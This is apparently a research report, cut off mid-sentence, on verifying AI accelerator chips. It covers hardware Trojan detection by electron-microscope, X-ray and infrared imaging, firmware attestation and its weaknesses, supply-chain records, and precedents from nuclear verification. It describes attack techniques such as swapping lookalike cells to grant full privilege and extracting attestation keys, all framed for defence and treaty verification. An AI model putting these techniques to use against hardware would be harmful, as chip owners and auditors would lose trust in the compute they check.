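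In bunniestudios' *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (2026), the hardware designer Andrew "bunnie" Huang describes how an attacker could add a few kilobytes of memory to a small chip without changing the size of the die. Normal differences between chips would hide the extra power use. A software search is very unlikely to find the memory if it responds only after a secret sequence of words, but even the smallest memory block is conspicuous in an image.

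### From chip to cell-by-cell comparison

A chip's transistors lie at the bottom, under a dozen or more layers of metal wiring. Traditional delayering starts at the top and eventually exposes every layer. Puschner and colleagues used a shorter process in their 2023 experiment. They milled into the chip from the back, dissolved the remaining silicon with choline hydroxide, and photographed the underside of the lowest layer with a scanning electron microscope. In these pictures, vias (tiny vertical metal connections) appear as bright dots. One layer is enough to identify most cells, but it doesn't show how the wires above connect them, so this method would miss a Trojan that only rerouted wires.

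The microscope takes thousands of overlapping pictures, which software stitches into one image. The layout file lists the position, outline and type of every cell. To match this image to the layout, the researchers had to mirror the image, because they had photographed the chip from behind, and correct its perspective, because stitching errors had made it slightly trapezoidal. They could then cut out a separate picture of each cell.

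The software checks these pictures for bright dots where the layout has inactive filler cells, which should not show the vias of a working cell. For working cells, it uses one example of each type as a template and compares every other cell with the same label against it. If a cell's picture differs too much from the template, the software flags the cell for a person to examine.

### Forty changes in four chips

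One of the researchers, Thorben Moos, had designed the four chips during his doctoral research, so the team had both the chips and their layouts. Because nobody could add a Trojan to a finished chip, Moos altered the layout files instead, and his colleagues searched for the differences without knowing what he had changed or where, according to Innovations Report's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. In each file, he replaced four filler cells and six working cells at random positions with others of the same size.

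| Manufacturing process | Cells | Area imaged | Imaging time | Analysis time | Filler changes found | Working-cell changes found | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 2.09 mm² | 34 hours | 2 hours | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 1.85 mm² | 23 hours | 3 hours | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 1.05 mm² | 53 hours | 5 hours | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 |
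| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 0.96 mm² | 36 hours | 4 hours | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes and wrongly flagged 517 cells, 161 of them because of debris or dust. The researchers counted 3.4 million cells in total, so the false-alarm rate is one cell in 6,600. Innovations Report gives 500 false flags among more than 1.5 million cells, rounding the number of flags and using a lower total that may leave out filler. At a minute per picture, one person could review all the flagged cells in about nine hours.

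Walendy, e7p and Becker point out in *Unlocking Hardware Security* that the work requires a laboratory with milling equipment, etching chemicals and an electron microscope, but the analysis runs on ordinary computers. Two or three days per chip is fast for this field, where earlier estimates ran to months, though the areas imaged were tiny.

A real Trojan would be easier to find than the random changes in one respect, because it usually needs several cells and finding any one of them exposes it. If each cell had an even chance of escaping, as the replaced cells at 28 nm did, a five-cell Trojan would escape only 3% of the time. But it would be harder to find in another respect, because a competent attacker would choose replacements that looked like the originals, which Moos did not do.

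### Cells that look alike

Puschner and colleagues suggested that they missed changes at 28 nm because the images were noisier, a single speck of dust could hide a whole row of cells, and many cells looked similar. They hoped that machine learning, a clean room and a microscope designed for chips would help. They also published their images and altered layouts as *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*, without revealing where the changes were, so that others could try to find them.

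Dorschel and colleagues used this collection to separate the effects of poor images from those of similar cells. They took 50 pictures of each cell type, lined them up, and kept only the vias that appeared in most of them. This removes nearly all the noise and leaves an average pattern for each type. They then scored the similarity of two types as

s = M / (M + U)

where M is the number of matched pairs of vias and U is the number of vias without a match. Two versions of an OR gate with 12 matches and four unmatched vias, for example, score 12/16, or 0.75.

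Their program flags a possible Trojan when another cell type fits a picture clearly better than the type named in the layout. A speck of dust that resembles a via usually makes every type fit worse, so it shouldn't change which one fits best. The program found all 24 replaced working cells, including the three the original team had missed. False positives fell from 343 to 91 at 28 nm and from 136 to 30 at 90 nm, but rose from 11 to 16 at 40 nm. At 65 nm they rose from six to more than 5,000, because bright blemishes in the images looked like vias. Dorschel and colleagues say the method reduced false positives on three of the four chips, but in their own results the number fell on only two. They recommend using it together with template matching, which works better on the 65 nm images.

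An inspection that finds all 24 can still miss some swaps, because some cells with different functions have the same via pattern. The 28 nm library (the set of cells available to designers) has five such pairs, and the 90 nm and 40 nm libraries have one each. The closest pair at 65 nm scores 0.97. Most of these pairs are logical opposites, such as an inverter, which turns a 1 into a 0, and a buffer, which passes it on unchanged. If an attacker swaps one for the other, sharper images of this kind will not reveal the swap. Photographing the lowest metal layer from the front would also show little or no difference for some pairs.

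The average similarity between cells was 0.50 at 28 nm and between 0.35 and 0.37 in the three older libraries. Dorschel and colleagues expect it to rise further in newer processes. That is plausible, since smaller cells have more regular layouts, but the only evidence is one 28 nm library, and similarity did not rise steadily from 90 to 40 nm. They also cite Liu and colleagues, who found many similar cells but no identical via patterns in a 55 nm library.

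The researchers altered the layout of Ibex, an open-source processor core, to show what an attacker could do with these pairs. Three swaps at 65 nm, or two at 28 nm, made the processor treat every program as fully privileged, so any program could read protected keys. The swapped cells connect to the wires at the same points, so nothing else had to move. The researchers simulated the design but did not manufacture it.

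A functional test would expose this Trojan as soon as a program succeeded at a forbidden operation. To avoid that, the attacker would have to add a trigger, which requires altering many more cells, each of which would need a lookalike. Functional tests and imaging therefore work better together than either does alone.

Designers can also avoid using the lookalike cells. When Dorschel and colleagues barred the nine cell types in the five 28 nm pairs from the Ibex design, its area grew by 0.013% and its power consumption by 0.022%. An attacker could still insert one of the barred cells, but it would no longer resemble the cell it replaced. Designers have to make this change before manufacture, so it doesn't help the buyer of an existing accelerator. It also doesn't help against changes to the silicon's doping (the impurities that make transistors work), which ordinary electron-microscope images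 don't reliably show. A later section covers doping changes.

### X-ray ptychography

X-rays pass through metal and silicon, so they can image all the wiring without removing any layers. No available X-ray lens can focus finely enough to show a transistor, so ptychography uses a computer in place of the lens. The operator shines a narrow, laser-like X-ray beam at thousands of spots on the chip, and a detector records how the chip scatters the beam at each one. Because neighbouring spots overlap, the computer can work out a structure that fits all the recordings. Repeating this from many angles gives a three-dimensional image.

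A team led from Switzerland's Paul Scherrer Institute reached an X-ray imaging resolution of 15 nanometres in 2017 and 4 nanometres in 2024. According to the institute's *New X-ray world record*, a slight wobble in the beam had been blurring the images. The team replaced each long exposure with many short ones, used them to track the wobble, and combined those in which the beam was in the same place. The chip they imaged was made with a 7 nm process, so it is much closer to a current accelerator than any chip in the Bochum experiment.

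*High-performance 4-nm-resolution X-ray tomography using burst ptychography* reports an imaging speed of 14,000 resolution elements (the smallest distinguishable volumes) per second. The image took 40 hours and covered a sample less than five micrometres wide, which the team had cut out of the chip. The imaging is non-destructive in that the sample survives it, but cutting out the sample destroyed the chip.

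A variant called laminography tilts the whole chip in the beam, which avoids cutting out a sample. In *The Naked Chip*, Levi and Aeppli (2022) describe a test on chips from a 16 nm process. Like Moos, they planted a small discrepancy in the design file, and it was immediately obvious when they compared the file with the image. But the X-rays penetrate only about 30 micrometres, and an ordinary die is several hundred micrometres thick. An auditor would have to take the die out of its package and grind it down, and the accelerator could hardly return to service afterwards.

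Levi and Aeppli's measurements suggest that mapping a processor's entire wiring with X-rays takes far longer than the "more than a day" they stated. Imaging a square 300 micrometres on a side took 30 hours at 500-nanometre resolution, and imaging an area 40 micrometres wide took 60 hours at 19-nanometre resolution. They expected brighter X-ray sources and better optics to eventually deliver 10,000 times as much light.

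In USC Viterbi's *Researchers demonstrate 3D x-ray imaging of integrated circuits* (2024), Levi said that with a few upgrades there was no real barrier to offering chip imaging at below one nanometre as a service. A year later, he co-authored *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues, 2025), which reports that such methods lack the throughput for large-scale inspection. Both statements can be true if the service examines only small regions, which seems to be the most useful application of the method today.

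The work also requires a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces very bright X-rays. The upgrade to the Swiss synchrotron could in theory cut the 40-hour scan to one hour, according to Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024). *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) notes that commercial laboratory scanners typically resolve only 300 nanometres to 1 micrometre. At that resolution, they can find an extra die in a package but not an extra gate.

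### Infrared inspection through the back

Huang's method, which he calls IRIS, is much cheaper and leaves the chip on its circuit board. Like laser logic state imaging, it uses near-infrared light to image the chip through its back, but it needs only an ordinary camera sensor. According to *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (2023), at 1,000 nanometres the sensor has about a tenth of its peak sensitivity and 0.3 millimetres of silicon lets through about a tenth of the light. This makes the signal roughly a hundred times weaker than in visible light, but still strong enough for a photograph.

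bunniestudios' *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates* reports that Huang's automated microscope resolves details of about one micrometre and takes seconds to image each square millimetre. The wavelength of the light limits the resolution, so a better camera would not help much. On a chip from a 130 nm process, Huang can almost count individual gates. At 22 nm, a gate may be only a few pixels wide, and he can only rule out hidden logic larger than a couple of dozen flip-flops. The wires above the lowest metal layer are mostly invisible.

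Memory is easier to check because it comes in large, regular blocks with visible supporting circuits. On the 22 nm Baochip-1x, Huang could rule out an extra block and count the columns in the existing ones, but he could not rule out that someone with unusual access at the foundry had added one extra row, which might be enough to hide a copy of a cryptographic key.

Huang proposes combining infrared images with scan-chain tests, which can check circuits too small for the images to resolve. A tampered chip could recognise a scan and give correct answers while it ran, but this would take extra gates. The image limits how many extra gates an attacker can hide, and a sufficiently complicated test would require more than that. Huang estimates that on the most advanced chips, an infrared image could reliably expose the cheating circuit only if it needed hundreds of gates. He has not proved that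 any particular test requires that many. Most manufacturers also keep their scan chains secret or disable them after the factory test.

### Measurements during fabrication

An auditor inside the foundry could inspect each layer of a chip before the next one covers it, without destroying the chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists oversight of manufacturing as an alternative or addition to opening finished chips. Foundries already measure wafers between steps, using fast optical instruments to find defects and slower electron beams to examine fine details.

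These measurements are meant to find defects, however, often by comparing neighbouring dies, which would miss a Trojan in the masks. The auditor would need to compare each layer with the designer's layout instead. Optical instruments can scan whole wafers but don't resolve the smallest features, while electron beams resolve them only over small areas. Neither can find a component added later, during packaging. The main difficulty is that the foundry would own the instruments, so an auditor who suspects the foundry would have to control them or bring others.

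### From test chips to an accelerator

The H100's die is 814 square millimetres, nearly 850 times the area that Puschner and colleagues imaged on their 28 nm chip. The table shows how long one instrument would take to image the whole die if it maintained the published speeds. The estimate for the 4-nanometre X-ray method assumes that the circuitry is five micrometres thick.

| Method | Resolution | Published speed | Time for one H100 die |
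|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscope, lowest layer only | Enough for most 28 nm cells | 0.96 mm² in 36 hours | 3.5 years |
| X-ray ptychography | 4 nm | 14,000 elements per second | 140,000 years |
| X-ray laminography, fine | 19 nm | 40 µm square in 60 hours | 3,500 years |
| X-ray laminography, coarse | 500 nm | 0.3 mm square in 30 hours | 31 years |
| Infrared | About 1 µm | A few seconds per mm² | About an hour |

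If brighter sources and better optics made fine laminography 10,000 times faster, a scan would take about four months. Infrared imaging is already fast enough, but it is too coarse to show individual gates, because one square micrometre of an H100 holds about 25 simple ones. An infrared image could expose a substitute chip by showing whether the die has the right number of multiprocessors and memory blocks, but it would not show a small Trojan.

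The 3.5-year estimate for the electron microscope is too low, because the H100's features are much finer and need smaller pixels. The die has room for about 20 billion four-transistor gates. If the microscope spent as long on each gate as it did on each cell of the 28 nm chip, it would need 56 years to image the lowest layer alone. A microscope designed for chips would be faster, but probably not by enough to make using a single instrument practical.

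False flags would also increase. At the rate that Dorschel and colleagues achieved at 28 nm, 20 billion gates would produce about 1.2 million flags. Reviewing them at a minute each would take one person ten working years. The real number of flags might be lower, because much of the die is memory, whose cells repeat regularly enough for software to compare each one with its neighbours. But it might be higher if lookalike cells are more common in newer libraries.

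Each memory stack beside an H100 contains several dies, which the auditor must separate and image one by one. If a package has one processor die on top of another, infrared light from above will show only the upper one clearly. Some new processes, such as Intel's 18A, put power wiring on the back of the die, where it would block infrared light and cover the surface that Puschner and colleagues photographed.

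### Working on many layers and chips at once

Baker and colleagues consider whether an international inspector could find Trojans in time to matter, given that modern chips have up to 100 layers. Their inspector would open a random sample and divide the work in three ways:

- **By layer.** For a chip with 100 layers, open 100 copies, stop at a different layer in each, and photograph all the layers at the same time.
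- **By sample.** Photograph the same layer on several chips at once, since the inspector needs several images to remove noise.
- **By region.** Use many electron beams on each layer, or cut the chip into slices. Machines that draw masks already use up to 260,000 beams, although they write patterns instead of photographing them.

By the estimate above, finishing the lowest layer of an H100 in a month would take about 670 beams, each as fast as the microscope in Bochum. The higher layers would need fewer beams because their features are coarser. Baker and colleagues say the expense would be significant but do not estimate it. At $30,000 per accelerator, using one chip for each of 100 layers would cost $3 million, and using three for each layer would cost $9 million. That is 0.3% of the price of 100,000 accelerators, so a large buyer or a government could afford to destroy the chips. The microscopes,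 and the staff to prepare 300 large dies without damaging them, may be harder to obtain.

Dividing the layers among copies works only if the copies are identical. A Trojan in the masks appears in every copy, so the inspector will photograph it no matter which copy is used for each layer. If the attacker altered only one of the 100 chips, the inspector will photograph just one layer of that chip, and that layer may not contain the change.

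The inspector could save much more by imaging only certain components, such as the security module that holds the chip's keys and checks its firmware. At the slower rate, a single beam would take about 25 days to image each layer of a one-square-millimetre block. Baker and colleagues consider the security module the most important block because their scheme relies on it to report what the chip is doing. But they warn that a genuine security module could be a decoy with no real control over the rest of the chip, so the inspector would also have to trace its connections. Imaging only this module would also miss a Trojan in the arithmetic circuits.

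Even with perfect images, an inspector must confirm that the layout matches the intended circuit. One who trusts the designer can skip this and compare the images with the layout file. Otherwise, software must reconstruct the circuit from the images. How to check a scanned layout against the designer's code is an open research problem, according to Baker and colleagues.

### Using imaged chips as a reference for the rest

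Imaging can also supply the reference for side-channel tests, as in the fingerprinting procedure of Agrawal and colleagues. The auditor measures a random sample of chips before opening and imaging them. If the images match the layout, the measurements become a certified reference for the unopened chips. A later section covers the statistics of how many chips to open.

Imaging and side-channel measurements detect different attacks. If the foundry altered the masks, the images should reveal the Trojan without any side-channel measurements. If an attacker altered only a few chips, the sample will probably miss them, and the auditor depends on the side-channel comparison to find them. Imaging makes the reference trustworthy but doesn't reduce process variation, so a Trojan of a thousand gates remains just as hard to detect in an H100's power consumption.

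An auditor also needs recordings from at least dozens of clean chips to learn how much they vary, but fully imaging even one accelerator is a huge task. The auditor could image a few chips, then add others to the reference if their recordings closely resemble those of the imaged ones, as in the grouping method of Nguyen and colleagues. The auditor could mistakenly add a tampered chip this way, but only if its Trojan had too little effect for the test to detect anyway.

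The combination of imaging and side-channel measurements is also weak against lookalike cells. Dorschel and colleagues did not test side-channel measurements on their swapped cells, but they expect detection to be highly challenging. An inverter and a buffer of the same width probably differ too little in power consumption to detect on a large chip, so both methods could miss the same swap.

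## Relying on the maker's keys and supply records

Imaging a single accelerator could take years and would destroy it. Chip vendors and large cloud companies mostly rely on a check that works on every chip and leaves it running. The maker puts a secret key in each chip, which the chip uses to sign a statement identifying itself and its loaded firmware. The maker and the buyer can also keep records of where each chip has been.

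The argument for this approach is that attackers are likely to choose easier methods than editing a foundry's masks, which requires inside access and knowledge of the design. Selling a fake, relabelling a cheap part or loading altered firmware is much easier, and a signed statement can expose all three. The replica servers in the Supermicro smuggling case could not have signed anything, because they didn't work. Process variation doesn't affect the check, since a signature is either valid or invalid. The publicly known cases are fairly consistent with attackers preferring the easier methods, although a dormant Trojan would leave no public record.

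### How attestation works

An owner can't rely on a computer's code to report whether it has been altered, because altered code can return any answer. Google's *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025) describes the usual solution, in which one small component that the owner trusts, called a root of trust, checks the rest. It may be a separate chip or a block inside a larger one.

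Attestation uses a pair of keys. The chip signs with a private key that it never reveals, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The process has four steps:

1. At the factory, the chip receives or generates a random secret, which it stores permanently, often in fuses (tiny links that can change state only once). It derives its private key from the secret. The maker records the public key and signs a certificate for it.
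2. At start-up, the root of trust calculates a hash of the firmware before running it. A hash is a fixed-length number that changes unpredictably if even one bit of the firmware changes. Engineers call this step measurement.
3. The auditor sends the chip a random number. The chip returns a signed report with that number and the measurements. The number shows that the report is new, so an attacker can't replay an old one.
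4. The auditor checks the signature and the maker's certificate, then compares the measurements with the values that the maker has published for genuine firmware.

Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains* describes a version in which an attestation service does the last step. The service keeps a database of public keys collected during manufacturing, and issues a certificate if the firmware is acceptable and the signature matches one of those keys.

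Firmware usually loads in stages, and each stage measures the next. A scheme called DICE also gives each stage its own secret:

s(next) = F(s(current), H(next))

Here, s is a stage's secret, H is the hash of the next stage's firmware, and F is a function that nobody can practically run backwards. If an attacker alters the firmware, H changes, so the altered firmware receives a different secret and key and can't sign as the genuine firmware would.

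An attacker without the key could try to guess it. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, a specification for a root of trust, treats any cryptographic method weaker than 128 bits as providing no security. At 128 bits, guessing the key is as unlikely to succeed as setting off a 128-bit trigger with random data.

False alarms still happen, but they come from incomplete records of which measurements are legitimate. For some GPUs in its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, Nvidia added a repair mechanism that permanently switches off faulty memory channels. The repair changes the measurements, and older drivers don't recognise the new values as legitimate. Nvidia warned customers that an untampered GPU could therefore fail attestation.

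### Caliptra, a shared root of trust

Caliptra began in the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-centre designs. Caliptra covers processors, GPUs, network cards and drives, and its developers publish its circuit description and firmware. They intend chipmakers to build it into their chips unchanged.

The designers put the security hardware inside the chip because an attacker with reasonable skill can bypass a separate security chip by inserting a device on the wires that lead to it. The specification lists attacks that use power analysis, voltage faults and heat, but excludes any that require opening the package.

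Because the design is published, an auditor can look for flaws in it without the maker's permission. But CHIPS Alliance leaves it to the chipmaker to turn the design into silicon, including integration at the foundry and the tests and set-up that follow manufacturing. To confirm that a chip contains the published circuit, with nothing added, an auditor would need the chipmaker's layout and a microscope.

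The factory secret is also a weak point, because someone who copied it during manufacturing could later impersonate the chip. Caliptra stores the secret in scrambled form, and the key that unscrambles it is part of the circuit design for that type of chip. This protects against a worker who can read the fuses but doesn't know the design. It offers less protection against a foundry, which has the layout. CHIPS Alliance calls security during manufacturing critical but treats it as outside the scope of the specification.

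### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in 2025 as a free service for monitoring data-centre GPUs. The customer installs a program, called an agent, on each server. The agent collects the GPU's signed measurements and sends them to Nvidia's attestation service, which compares them with reference values and returns a pass or a fail. According to Nvidia, the checks run daily or on demand, and the agent is open source and can't change the server's configuration. Fleet Intelligence monitors Hopper GPUs but attests only the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Customers can attest Hopper GPUs with Nvidia's other tools.

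In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud providers in the region had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require the service for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States. Customers would use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the US Department of Commerce. At the time, the service covered more than 100,000 GPUs.

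According to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026), Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which chip generations it covers, or what happens to companies that refuse. If it covers Hopper, the attestation feature will have to work on older chips or the auditors will need another tool.

The signature identifies the GPU but not its location, as *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out. Nvidia's location software uses network delays and data from the GPU, according to Tom's Hardware. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply received within 10 milliseconds must come from less than 1,000 kilometres away. An operator can add delay to make a machine seem further away, but can't make it seem nearer than the speed of light allows. The delay shows where the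 GPU is only if the reply must come from the GPU itself, and the time it takes to sign the reply makes the estimate less precise.

A smuggler would presumably not install the agent. The auditor would then have to notice that a GPU was not reporting, which requires a list of the GPUs each customer should have. Nvidia says it will also continue to visit customers' sites after delivery. These measures address diverted chips more directly than altered ones, since a smuggled accelerator is usually genuine and would pass attestation wherever it was.

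### Records of parts and owners

A signature can't show that a chip is stolen, or that a seller is passing off a used chip as new. The buyer needs a record of the chip's history to detect either. Keeping one is difficult because a semiconductor company can have more than 16,000 suppliers, according to ACM Queue.

The most detailed public guidance comes from NIST, the US standards agency. In *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (SP 1800-34), Diamond, Grayson and colleagues (2022) built and tested a system for checking the parts inside laptops and servers. The manufacturer stores a verifiable record of each machine's components. The buyer's software compares this record with the components it finds, on delivery and while the machine is in use.

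This check should catch a swapped drive or network card that identifies itself differently from the original. It would probably miss an implant like those in the Ledger wallets, because software can only list components that respond to it. The trials used laptops, servers and hard drives, but no AI accelerators. Some of the tools were proofs of concept, and Diamond and colleagues warned adopters to expect gaps.

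Large cloud companies have their own procedures. Google's is partly public because the chip-software company Cadence reported on an older Google talk. Google gave each of its own security chips a serial number at the factory, had the chip generate a key, and registered the chip's identity in a secure database elsewhere. Once installed, the chip could prove that the server belonged to Google.

In January 2026, Google and Microsoft presented "Trustworthy Ingestion of Secure Silicon" at a NIST workshop. NIST's summary, *Chip Traceability Viewpoint* (Andersen, Eilertson and colleagues, 2026), gives their reasoning but no procedure. The two companies argued that cloud providers must verify that their hardware is authentic, because customers depend on it for confidentiality and correct results, and that providers can't do this alone. IBM also described a way to look for tampering during fabrication.

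The other participants broadly agreed that no company could solve the problem alone. But Lightman, Amberiadis and Rekhi report in *Semiconductor Supply Chain & Traceability Effort at NIST* that few wanted to replace their own tracking systems with a universal one, and that companies were reluctant to share proprietary data. The participants also disagreed about who should pay. Packages that combine dies from several vendors make the task harder, because the buyer must check a network of suppliers.

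The cloud group aimed to agree within six months on the minimum information to record about each chip, and then to run a trial. NIST planned a prototype and will probably hold another workshop in spring 2027. At an earlier workshop, Matthew Areno of Intel acknowledged that the industry had no standard way even to describe the phases of a chip's supply chain (Rekhi, Kuhn and colleagues, 2025, *Workshop on Enhancing Security of Devices and Components Across the Supply Chain*).

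### What the SL5 Standard asks of AI developers

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group with participants from leading AI companies and government, develops security requirements for those companies. Its draft standard assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years on an operation with a budget of up to $1 billion. Such an attacker might well consider altering a chip's circuitry.

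In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) ask developers to test a sample of accelerators before accepting them. The tests should confirm that the server's CPU can't read the accelerator's protected memory, that attestation produces valid proofs, and that the accelerator rejects unsigned firmware. The standard also calls for developers to inspect critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, using techniques such as radiography, material analysis and electrical testing.

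These controls don't specify how many accelerators to test, how to choose them, what result counts as a pass, or what reference to compare them with. For the physical inspection, Thiergart and colleagues refer readers to general NIST guidance on supply chains. "Electrical testing" could mean anything from checking for short circuits to the power fingerprinting described by Agrawal and colleagues.

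The three acceptance tests only confirm that security features work, so an accelerator with a dormant Trojan could pass them all. Thiergart and colleagues warn that someone who can modify a chip during manufacturing can install a backdoor that bypasses every other protection, and they ask chipmakers to use anti-tamper technology during design and manufacture. The developer who buys the accelerators has no corresponding test for whether that technology worked. The document is version 0.1, and its authors expect to revise it substantially.

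### What a valid signature leaves unchecked

A valid signature on a GPU's attestation report shows that a device with a key certified by Nvidia produced the report, which gives the firmware measurements that the device recorded. The signature doesn't show that the device's circuits match the design. Nvidia tells customers that attestation cryptographically proves that a GPU is genuine and runs authentic firmware, which is therefore true only in a narrow sense.

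A Trojan in the arithmetic circuits changes neither the key nor the firmware, so the chip produces the same report as a clean one. If the foundry altered the root of trust itself, the chip could report the expected hash no matter what firmware it had loaded. Research on attestation generally does not address this problem. For example, *PAL*M* (2026), which uses attestation to prove properties of large AI models, assumes that the H100 hardware is trustworthy.

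| Tampering | Likely result of GPU attestation | What else could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-working replica | No signature | Switching it on |
| Genuine chip with a false label | Valid signature that identifies the real chip | Speed and memory tests |
| Altered GPU firmware | Measurements don't match | Reading out the firmware |
| Altered firmware in the management controller | Pass | Separate attestation of the controller |
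| Component added to the board | Pass | Visual inspection or X-rays |
| Trojan in the arithmetic circuits | Pass | Imaging, or a test that fires the trigger |
| Imitation chip with a stolen key | Pass until the maker cancels the key | Speed tests, or two chips with one identity |

The Ledger implants are a real example of an added component, and the wallet's authenticity test missed them. They also weaken the argument that attackers prefer methods that cryptographic identity checks can detect, because these attackers chose one that the checks could not detect and that didn't require a foundry.

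### Exposed keys and the vendors' replies

The keys are not always safe. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack on recent Intel and AMD server processors. It targets the trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor meant to keep data secret even from the machine's owner. The attacker needs physical access to the machine to place a device on the connection between the processor and its memory.

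The attack affects GPUs indirectly, because Nvidia's system for protecting data on a GPU depends on the server's processor to establish trust. The researchers said they had also broken GPU attestation, according to SecurityWeek. *πCreds* (2026) concludes that extracting attestation keys this way is practical and completely invalidates the guarantees.

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says that physical attacks of this type remain outside the scope of the company's protections. AMD gave the same reason for planning no fix, according to The Hacker News (2025), which also reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside the laboratory. But in December 2025 AMD issued updates for another physical attack, which could let someone run code on its security processor, even though it considered that attack out of scope too, according to AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*.

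*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that researchers used software alone, without physical access, to extract the root secret behind the attestation keys of an older AMD server processor, EPYC Milan. With that secret, an attacker can forge a report for any firmware version, so a machine running outdated, vulnerable firmware could appear up to date.

Neither finding involved a key stored inside a GPU, so they matter less to an auditor checking only whether a GPU is genuine than to a customer relying on the whole server to keep data secret. They still show that a determined attacker can extract keys from commercial chips made by experienced manufacturers.

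Supply records make attestation more useful even when some keys have leaked. An attacker can use one stolen key in any number of imitations if the auditor accepts any device with a valid certificate. But if the auditor checks each device's identity against a list of delivered chips, two devices with the same identity will stand out, and the maker can then cancel the certificate.

Excluding physical attacks is reasonable for a vendor whose customers keep their servers in guarded buildings, but it suits an auditor less well. A buyer worries about the weeks a chip spends with shippers and resellers, and a treaty inspector may suspect the data centre's operator, who always has physical access.

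### Dependence on the maker

An auditor who uses attestation also depends on the maker's security. Nvidia certifies the keys, runs the main verification service and publishes the reference values, which it generates when it builds the firmware and drivers. If someone inserted malicious code into the firmware before Nvidia built and signed it, the reference values would match the malicious version and every affected GPU would pass. Someone who stole the key Nvidia uses to certify chips could create valid identities for imitations.

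Using another company's verifier only partly reduces this dependence. Intel offers one that can check a GPU's report without sending it to Nvidia's service, but it still gets its reference values from Nvidia. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) found that outside experts also have difficulty examining the system because Nvidia has published few detailed specifications. An open root of trust such as Caliptra would make the design easier to examine, but the maker would still hold the certification keys. An auditor who distrusts the maker, as Chinese regulators distrust Nvidia, therefore learns little from a valid signature.

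## Distrusting every chip and cross-checking its work

An auditor who distrusts the maker can cross-check the chips' work instead of trying to prove that any chip is clean. If chips from unrelated suppliers agree on an answer, that answer is probably right, even if one of the chips contains a Trojan.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) makes a detailed case for this approach. It is a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. The paper considers a treaty between rival states such as the United States and China. One state operates AI data centres, and the other wants to know what the chips are doing without necessarily learning the operator's secrets.

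In this setting, Cankaya would not trust any processor that a country had not made and assembled itself, even after an inspection. Cankaya would therefore give very low priority to research on building accelerators or general-purpose processors that two rival states could both trust. An attacker can tamper with a chip by changing its doping, without adding any gates, as a later section explains. Even a processor free of tampering would not be enough, because the transceiver at the end of an optical fibre has its own signal processor, which turns light into bits. Making such parts trustworthy even for one country takes years, but Cankaya wants a system that governments could install within weeks or months.

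### The precedent from nuclear arms control

Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem. They could confirm that a warhead is real by measuring its radiation, but the measurements would reveal its design. Since the early 1990s, researchers have therefore tried to build information barriers, devices that take the measurement and display only a pass or a fail. The host country must be sure that the device doesn't leak the measurement, and the inspector must be sure that the host hasn't rigged it to pass a fake.

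*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) reviews the main attempts to build devices for these measurements. Most designers aimed for simplicity but ended up with fairly complex hardware or software, and one system ran Windows XP. After thirty years, no device had satisfied both sides, which Kütt and Glaser attribute to a lack of trust in the electronics.

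Cankaya also quotes a claim from "one review" that there is "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system". The link appears to lead to *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (2016), by Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues, which is a research paper rather than a review. It proposes a way to identify warheads without electronics or software while protecting their secrets, so Kemp and colleagues had a reason to stress the weaknesses of electronics. But other researchers hold similar views. According to *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017), it may never be possible to prove satisfactorily that an electronic information barrier has no hidden functions. Kütt and Glaser were also promoting an alternative to modern electronics, but thirty years without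 an accepted system is good evidence for their view.

Researchers built an information barrier for warhead inspections from an Apple IIe, a home computer of the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor has only 4,237 transistors, and enthusiasts have reconstructed the whole circuit from photographs. A chip designed in the 1970s is also unlikely to contain a Trojan aimed at an inspection decades later.

Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, avoided digital chips by using about 500 separate analog parts, such as resistors and single transistors, which an inspector can X-ray or take apart. The device distinguished highly enriched uranium from depleted uranium. They concede that someone could still substitute a malicious part during manufacture or shipping, and they leave certifying parts to future work. Philippe, Goldston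 and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, compared two objects using neutron detectors that need no electronics.

Nobody could make an accelerator as simple as a 6502 processor. If a 6502 takes about 130 clock cycles to multiply two small numbers, it would need about 2,000 years to do the multiplications an H100 can do in a second. So an auditor could use simple electronics to monitor accelerators, but not to replace them.

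### Repeating a sample of the work

Cankaya's design therefore keeps the complex chips but doesn't trust them. It works as follows:

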